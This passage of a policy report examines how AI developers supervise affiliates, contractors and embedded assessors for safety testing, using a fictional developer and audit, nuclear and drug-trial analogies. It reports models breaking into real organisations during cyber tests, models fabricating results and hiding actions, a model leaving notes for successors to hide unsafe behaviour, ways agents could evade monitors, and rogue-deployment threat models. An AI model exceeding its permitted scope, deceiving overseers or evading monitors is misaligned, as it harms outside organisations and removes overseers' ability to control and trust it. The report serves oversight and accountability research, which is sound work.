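|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Equally good, shared errors | 20% | 60% | 12 |
| Weaker, independent errors | 50% | 50% | 10 |

In general, the share of faults both checkers miss equals the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second also misses. That second share can't be inferred from a checker's overall record. In the middle row, the affiliate misses only 8 of the 80 faults that Larkfield Inc. caught, so it looks just as accurate as the independent checker in the row above. The affiliate is weak only on the faults nobody has found yet, which are the ones that matter.

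The last row shows the best reason to bring in outsiders even when they know less. An outsider that misses half the faults leaves fewer behind than the skilled affiliate does, provided that the outsider's errors are independent. With these numbers, the affiliate is the better second checker only if the outsider misses more than 60% of faults. Poor access could push an outsider's miss rate that high, so giving outsiders very little access weakens the case for using them.

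Teams that work separately can still make the same errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would explain, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. An outside tester that uses the same public benchmark as the developer could also repeat the developer's errors, so common ownership is only one source of shared error.

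A group can reduce the overlap without selling a subsidiary, though both teams would still have the same owner. Larkfield UK could write its own cyber test from a description of the risk, before seeing the contractor's tasks or score. Larkfield Inc. could also plant known faults, such as a broken scoring script, and count how many both teams missed. This would give the group an estimate of the 60% in the example, but only for faults that someone thought to plant.

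### How auditors supervise work across a group

Financial auditing has the most developed rules for relying on checks carried out across a group. A multinational's accounts combine those of subsidiaries in dozens of countries. One auditor signs an opinion on the whole, but local auditors do much of the work. The international rules are in ISA 600 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2022. For companies listed in America, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules, and its amended standards on using other auditors apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

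The lead auditor starts with the group's risks, identifies where a serious error could arise, and uses that to decide what work each subsidiary needs. Larkfield Inc. skipped this step. If it had asked where in the group the cyber risk might change, it would have found the British harness and the Irish browsing tool and included both in its test plan.

Under ISA 600, the lead auditor also gives local auditors a lower error limit than the group's, because small errors in several subsidiaries can add up to a large one. Larkfield, whose danger threshold is fifteen solved tasks, might similarly tell its affiliates to report any score above eleven, because a better harness and a browsing tool could each add a few tasks to a score measured without them.

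Next, the lead auditor checks whether each local auditor is competent, has enough time and is independent of the group. If a local auditor is not independent, ISA 600 requires the lead auditor to get the evidence without using that auditor. Larkfield UK would fail the independence check, however skilled its researchers are, because it is part of the group under examination.

Larkfield UK is more like a company's internal audit department. Another standard, ISA 610, lets an outside auditor use internal auditors' work after assessing their objectivity, competence and methods. The more judgement the work requires, the more of it the outside auditor must do itself. By that rule, an outsider might accept Larkfield UK's count of solved tasks after checking a sample, but should decide for itself whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

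The supervision rules transfer to AI more easily. Under the PCAOB's standards, the lead auditor must supervise riskier work more closely. It tells the other auditor what work to do, which risks to look for and how large an error is tolerable. It normally reviews a written description of the planned procedures and asks for any necessary changes. Afterwards, the other auditor affirms in writing whether it followed the instructions, and the lead auditor reviews its records.

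For Larkfield Inc., this would mean specifying the checkpoint, harness, tools and token budget before Larkfield UK began testing. Larkfield Inc. would also read the test plan and later inspect a sample of the raw logs, including some failed attempts. A written attestation from Larkfield UK would record who had promised what, but it would not replace the logs, because a team that misunderstood its instructions could sincerely confirm that it had followed them.

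Privacy or secrecy law may stop a local auditor from sending its papers abroad. The lead auditor can travel to read them, view them remotely or ask for a detailed memorandum. If it still cannot get enough evidence on something important, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Similarly, Larkfield UK might run a biological test with British government material that nobody at Larkfield Inc. is allowed to see. The parent could then report that its subsidiary ran the test and what the subsidiary concluded, but could not honestly claim to have verified the result.

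The collapse of the Italian food company Parmalat in 2003 shows the risk of relying on a subsidiary's auditor. Deloitte's Italian firm audited the group, while Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's accounts included nearly €4 billion supposedly held at Bank of America, supported by a forged letter. Neither auditor exposed the fraud in time, though both were outside Parmalat. A lead checker that accepts a subsidiary's result without checking the evidence can repeat its mistake, and a developer that relies on its own affiliate doesn't even have the protection of separate ownership.

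### Can the lead auditor divide the responsibility?

Under ISA 600, the lead auditor is responsible for the whole opinion, so an investor has one firm to question. The lead auditor's report must not mention the local auditors unless the law requires it. If it does mention them, it must also state that this does not reduce the lead auditor's responsibility.

As an exception, the PCAOB lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm if that firm is independent, holds the necessary licence and issues its own report. The lead auditor's report must name the other firm, explain the division and state how much that firm audited. If such firms together audit more than half of the company's assets or revenue, the lead auditor ordinarily has too small a role to lead the audit.

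Larkfield Inc. could not use this exception for Larkfield UK, because that affiliate is not independent. It could still make the same kind of disclosure, stating in its safety report which affiliate ran each test, who owns that affiliate and how much of the evidence came from it. Readers could then judge the overlap. A statement that "Larkfield UK is responsible for the biological tests" would help them find the right people to question, but Larkfield Inc. would still owe the duty under Article 55. Liability law determines whether someone harmed by the model could sue the parent or the subsidiary.

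The AI Act has a similar rule for notified bodies, the organisations that certify AI products (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*). A notified body may pass work to a subsidiary or subcontractor only if the provider whose product it is assessing agrees. It must ensure that the subsidiary or subcontractor meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, inform the authority that supervises it, and publish a list of its subsidiaries. It is fully responsible for the work it passes on.

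Article 33 covers the certification of high-risk AI systems, such as some systems for biometric identification, not the safety testing of frontier models. It also concerns the certifier's affiliates, whereas Larkfield UK belongs to the developer. Larkfield Inc. could still follow the article's terms voluntarily by publishing a list of the affiliates that test its models, checking their competence and accepting full responsibility for their mistakes.

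## Can a developer rely on contractors to run its safety tests?

A developer can rely on a contractor to run a safety test if the developer checks the set-up beforehand and can watch the run. Contractors have different owners from the developer, which removes one weakness of affiliates. But they often work on their own computers, where the developer sees less. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests at the same contractor, the security firm Irregular. In September Google confirmed that it had also had a case, during a test at Irregular in May.

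### What evaluation contractors do

Developers hire contractors for expertise they lack and for extra staff when they have many tests to run at once. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but do not replace it.

In cybersecurity, contractors build the test environments. The usual exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that outside partners offer more varied environments than the company could build alone.

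Other contractors supply red-teamers, who try to get past a model's safeguards, or subject specialists, who judge how useful its answers would be in practice. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of each model trained to answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

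The same firm can be a contractor on one project and an outside assessor on another. OpenAI has cited Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of published third-party work, and Meta calls the firm "independent", but in the 2026 cases Irregular was supplying test environments to its customers. When a safety report names a contractor, readers need to know which role it had.

### From specification to test report

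Larkfield, the made-up developer, would first tell its contractor which risk to test, which version of the model to use and what score would cross the danger threshold. It would also decide whether to switch off the model's cyber filters, as developers often do to measure what the underlying model can do. With the filters off, the test environment has to confine a model with fewer safeguards than customers normally get, so Larkfield should put in writing which machines the model may attack and whether it may use the internet.

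Next, the contractor invents a scenario and builds a simulated network around it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's account of the 2026 cases, describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a confidential database. Irregular says it typically checks that the fictional company's name does not belong to a real one. Larkfield should confirm this and have its own engineers test whether the network is closed.

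The exercise should have a few trial runs, because a mistake in the setup can make it impossible to solve. If the simulated target is switched off, for example, a persistent model may look for another one outside the permitted network. Larkfield should ask for evidence that the exercise can be solved within that network.

For the main run, Irregular typically performs thousands of simulations or more before a release, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and returns results in about 48 to 72 hours. Nobody can read that much output as it appears, so Larkfield and the contractor have to agree in advance on what software will monitor the runs, who will receive its warnings and who can stop the test.

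Finally, the contractor counts the successes and writes a report. Larkfield should read a sample of the raw transcripts before comparing the score with its threshold, because a summary will seldom show that the model cheated or that the environment was faulty.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's account of 30 July covered three cases, all in Irregular's environments. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second case, software that Claude Mythos 5 had put on a public registry ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release entered a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

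| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other three cases |
| May | The Irregular test behind Google's case |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a different test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its old tests and stops all cyber evaluations |
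| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January case |
| September | Google confirms its case |

OpenAI reported that its model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular's audit, which was still under way, had found no effect beyond the site's own data. Meta's model Muse Spark entered an outside company's network and made unauthorised changes there, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI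 testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted when it traced the other companies' cases to the firm.

Sharing a contractor exposed competing developers to the same mistake, much as having a common owner exposes affiliates to shared errors. Sharing the contractor also had one benefit, because Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after Anthropic notified Irregular.

### Who set up the tests?

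Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote the instructions for its own models. In those instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the environment was connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until the July review.

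Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor. OpenAI used similar words about the testing environment, which it had expected to be isolated.

Irregular agrees that it unintentionally made internet access available. It also argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet, and it promises a clearer process for agreeing each set-up with its customers. That promise fits Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding better than Meta's account, in which the contractor simply made an error. In these accounts, none of the four companies said who was responsible for confirming before the run that the connection was closed.

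They also disagree about how far the problem went. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and denies that the later disclosures were materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three cases involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. On the published facts, he is right. Irregular does not give the total number of incidents, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to use it again.

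Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives different explanations for the matching company name. It mentions a human oversight, an obscure web domain that its check did not find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, which will catch new domains but will not help much if the original check was careless.

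### Who was watching?

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the first three cases as they happened. Anthropic admits that both companies could have monitored the runs live and read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually it only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

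A small random sample would probably have missed these cases. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who checked a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. A 10% sample would have raised the chance to 47%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have needed to check about 40% of the transcripts, and would still have had to recognise the breach.

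Even the review of all 141,006 runs was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by the non-profit tester METR, Anthropic found another set of tests that had had internet access. This set included the January case, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported on 9 September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases as severe as the first four.

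Irregular describes monitoring as a hard problem. A cyber test consists of attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms about the behaviour the test is meant to produce. The incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling tests. His criticism seems fair for a test that was supposed to be offline, because software can flag any outside connection without judging whether an attack is legitimate.

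Monitoring can catch a problem much sooner, as an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute shows. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a cyber test that began on 25 July. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring did not prevent the problem, because the institute's models had by then carried out 19 unsanctioned actions or events, two of them by an OpenAI model. But the institute found the problem in three days, while Anthropic took about three months to find its April case and about seven to find its January case.

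The public still does not know who was responsible for the network logs at Irregular. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected those logs, who was supposed to review them, and whether anyone had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. He complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question.

### When did the affected organisations find out?

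Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the cases. It reached two of them before publishing its account, and neither had detected the intrusion, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected in the four cases.

OpenAI reported on 4 August that the affected third parties had been told. Irregular also says it ensured they were notified, though The Record mistakenly wrote that Irregular had not addressed this point. Neither company says when the parties were told, and Irregular does not explain who contacted them.

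Meta's timeline is less clear. According to Financial Express, Meta said Irregular had notified it immediately after the incident, but the article does not give the date of the test. If Irregular learned of the open connection only in late July, as Anthropic's account implies, it could not have notified Meta immediately after any earlier test.

These organisations had not agreed to take part in a test and had no reason to expect one. A contract between a developer and its tester should therefore state who will contact outsiders if something goes wrong, and how quickly. OpenAI has promised to set clearer procedures for this.

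### The model's part in the failure

In July, Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Claude had been told that everything was simulated and had apparently believed it. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence, questioned the models and examined their internal activity.

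They concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

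The research model stopped by itself, but this is less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test from different points.

This revision affects how responsibility is divided. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the breaches. But Irregular had no part in training Claude, and Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours before. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that its model might push beyond the limits of a test, and to check those limits itself.

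### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept these rules, and says it follows them internally too. Under the rules, the test environment should have no internet access by default, except for a single connection to the model. The tester should verify this before every evaluation.

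Before the main test, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment and try to escape it under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment. The tester should also check that the exercise can be solved. In several of the 2026 runs, the models turned to real targets after failing to reach the intended one.

The instructions must now list the allowed targets and actions and state each limit as an order. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. Monitoring software must check each run against the permitted scope, end any run that goes beyond it and alert a person.

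Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation. It plans to have people read more of the models' actions, set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions, and publish a paper on good practice. The Record's critics noted that Irregular names nobody responsible for these changes and gives outsiders no way to check them. Anthropic's rules are more specific, but they are also promises from a company that missed the problem. A customer could test either company's commitments by asking for the records of the checks before the next run.

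### Nuclear plants and drug trials

Other industries have had to decide who is responsible for safety when a contractor does the work. Under US federal rules, an applicant for a nuclear plant licence may delegate any part of its quality-assurance programme to contractors but remains responsible for the programme (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion I). Companies must also set out in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety, and people who check quality must be independent enough from cost and schedule pressures to raise problems.

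Clinical trials follow a similar principle under ICH E6(R3), an international guideline adopted in 2025. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, may transfer its activities to a service provider but retains ultimate responsibility for them. It has to choose a suitable provider and oversee the important work, including anything the provider subcontracts.

American drug law lets a sponsor transfer some or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for drug companies (21 CFR 312.52). The transfer must be in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some obligations, the document must describe each one it transfers, and the sponsor keeps any that are not described. The contractor must then follow the regulations for the obligations it has accepted, and the regulator can take the same action against the contractor as against a sponsor.

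The American drug rule would have helped with the misunderstanding in July. If the contract had listed "confirm that the environment has no internet connection before each run" among Irregular's obligations, Irregular would have known that the task was its own. If the contract had left it out, Anthropic would have known that nobody else would do it.

There is also a case for regulating contractors directly. Irregular supplied test environments to several competing developers, each of which could assume that the firm had checked its own work. A regulator with the power to inspect Irregular might have found the fault in a single inspection, on behalf of all its customers.

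Still, the nuclear rule fits the AI cases better. A transfer of obligations works in drug trials because the contractor becomes subject to detailed regulations that a regulator can enforce. The AI laws in force create no comparable duties for evaluation contractors. If Larkfield could transfer its duty today, regulators could no longer pursue Larkfield for breaching it, and they could not pursue the contractor either.

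The developer also makes decisions a contractor cannot take over. It trains the model, chooses to test it with fewer safeguards and decides whether to release it. Politicians have treated the developer as answerable whatever the contractor did. Meta had blamed Irregular, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's own containment, live detection of problems and procedure for authorising reduced safeguards. Anthropic took much the same position, choosing to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

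A sensible AI rule would keep the duty with the developer and borrow the written list from American drug law. Lawmakers could later give contractors their own duties without removing the developer's.

### What a developer needs to supervise a contractor

A developer needs a few experts of its own, even when it hires a contractor because it lacks expertise. They don't have to be able to build the whole test, but they do need to understand the network diagram, notice when the instructions contradict the set-up, and recognise a score that looks too low for the model. A company with nobody who can do this has to trust its contractor, however long the contract is. Larkfield Inc. could borrow these experts from Larkfield UK.

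It also needs live monitoring that does not depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in Anthropic's tests. In a sealed environment, a simple alarm for unexpected connections would add protection with little effort. Monitoring is harder when a test needs the internet, because the monitor must distinguish downloading a permitted tool from contacting a forbidden target.

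Somebody must then have the authority to stop the run. A contractor with results due in two or three days may hesitate to halt thousands of simulations over one odd connection, especially if the customer is waiting to release its model. The contract could require it to stop first and ask afterwards, with no penalty for a false alarm. A developer that hosts the model can also cut off access to it, even though the contractor owns the environment. Larkfield should name the person who may do this and make sure somebody is on duty throughout the test.

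Finally, the developer needs access to the raw logs, meaning the full transcripts and the record of network traffic. Developers sometimes give this up deliberately. OpenAI offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", under which it does not keep their exchanges with the model. This protects the test questions but leaves the contractor with the only copy of the evidence. Irregular itself recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

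When several developers use the same contractor, confidentiality terms can make it harder for the contractor to warn one developer about a problem it found while working for another. OpenAI's published sample contract terms treat a tester's findings on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, but allow disclosures required by law. A contractor bound by such terms might need permission before telling another customer what went wrong. Developers could solve this by agreeing beforehand that a contractor may warn its other customers about a fault in a shared environment, without identifying the model that exposed it.

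A developer's access to logs can also conflict with the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a signatory to get an outside evaluator's permission to keep test data. The developer and evaluator could agree that the evaluator keeps the questions and answers while the developer receives a live record of network connections. That record would have been enough to reveal the open connection in Irregular's environments.

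## What can outside assessors working inside a laboratory see and publish?

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work inside a developer and can examine unreleased models, training records and internal safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, after the test incidents of that summer. OpenAI's assessors may publish their own conclusions, but the company can ask them to leave out confidential evidence. Anthropic had not yet settled many terms of its arrangement when it named its first assessor.

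### Testing shortly before release

Outside testers used to see a model only near the end of its development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that in 2025 it gave o3's outside testers some early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. METR, one of those testers, had relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more effort would have produced higher scores, and warned that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

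More time would have improved the o3 tests, but Apollo Research and other specialists object to testing only after training. They argue that a tester who arrives then cannot catch misaligned behaviour as it develops, or see how the company's own staff use the model before its public release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example published by OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model would probably never have seen those notes.

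Late tests also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it detects a test and differently in real use. Training records can help an assessor judge whether to trust a good result. If a model never resists shutdown during a test, the developer may have trained it to pass that test, and only the training data would show this. TecnoAndroid credits the example to John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group.

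Apollo Research also argues that an outsider can read sensitive training records and publish only the conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without giving away secrets. It concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but outsiders can specialise in scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) and use that expertise at several companies. The weakness of this plan is that readers have to trust the assessor instead of the developer, because they can't repeat an inspection of private records as they could a test on a released model.

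### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were about to release a model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works). Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR also used its own tests, public sources and the findings of a separate red-teaming exercise at Anthropic.

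METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one highly resistant to the companies' security measures. It expected how resistant such a deployment could be to grow substantially within months. The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes. Some agents escaped test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

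METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing finished models, because the conclusion also depends on each company's security and monitoring. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

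Any company could also leave the project before it approved the disclosures, so one that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. The four companies in the report may be the ones with the least to hide, though nothing suggests that another company withdrew.

METR acknowledges other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some supporting details without telling readers. It depends on good relations with the companies, which affected how hard it resisted their redactions. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want those comparisons most. METR stands by its conclusions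 and says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents escaped a cyber test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the company let three outsiders investigate: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days among the three of them.

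METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The investigators said they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing.

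Relying on AI agents weakens some findings more than others. If an agent finds a message in which the attackers discuss their plan, a person can read it to confirm the finding. A finding that the attackers did nothing else is much weaker, because a person would have to read everything to confirm it.

METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR would ask, among other things, whether the agents deceived people, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour back to the model's training. They would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, as well as read transcripts.

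### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

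The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy was reasonable, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker or perhaps a misbehaving model, but that reason weakens once the flaw is repaired. Readers of the summary know that two outsiders found serious faults in three weeks, but they cannot judge how many faults remain.

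### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent assessors work inside his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded assessors can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

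OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any single agreement.

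| Assessor | Scope | Access | Length, payment and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Four months; two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR accepts no payment |
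| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Six weeks; no fee; one public report |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

Apollo's six researchers will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because a lack of detected attempts during internal use is weak evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces.

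METR can set its own priorities and repeat its experiments, but only on one training run. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for successful attempts, so the model may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Finding no problems in this run would not show that the next one was safe. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, as Mother Jones found, that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI were still discussing a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitors.

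Transluce is due to start in early December. It will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the work, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Such a study might have caught Larkfield's reliance on an outdated cyber test when it decided to release a model.

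Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and the description fits. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but a developer should not cite work done mainly for its own engineers as an independent assessment. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

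Anthropic said in September that it would name other assessors within weeks and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funding. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development. The findings prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

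### From what assessors see to what they publish

Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found a problem and that OpenAI had the evidence removed, and would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

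Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms in writing that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose Larkfield had an embedded assessor on these terms. A researcher mentions over lunch that the new British harness raises the model's cyber score from nine solved tasks to sixteen, one above the danger threshold. The assessor could ask Larkfield to attest to the new score. If Larkfield refused, the assessor could run the test itself, provided its access covered the harness. Otherwise, the assessor could report only that Larkfield had declined to confirm something, and explain how this affected its own conclusions.

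The attestation rule has some justification. People misremember figures and repeat rumours, and publishing a lunchtime remark could mislead readers or expose the employee who made it. An attestation also puts the company on record, which makes a later denial harder. But the rule lets the developer delay or block findings that the assessor cannot check another way, and those findings are the main reason to talk to employees.

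Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish any results about internal-only models, even though its staff will have access to at least one.

The ban on publishing such results weakens one of the main arguments for embedding. Assessors moved inside partly because late tests miss the risks of models that only the company's staff use. If Transluce finds such a risk, the public will read about it only if the company discloses it or the same problem appears in a released model.

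OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will read the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee. Because the committee can halt a release, it is a forum in Bovens's sense, though the foundation it belongs to has a stake in the company's success. This agreement does not guarantee government regulators access to the same report.

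### How the agreements compare with the minimum conditions

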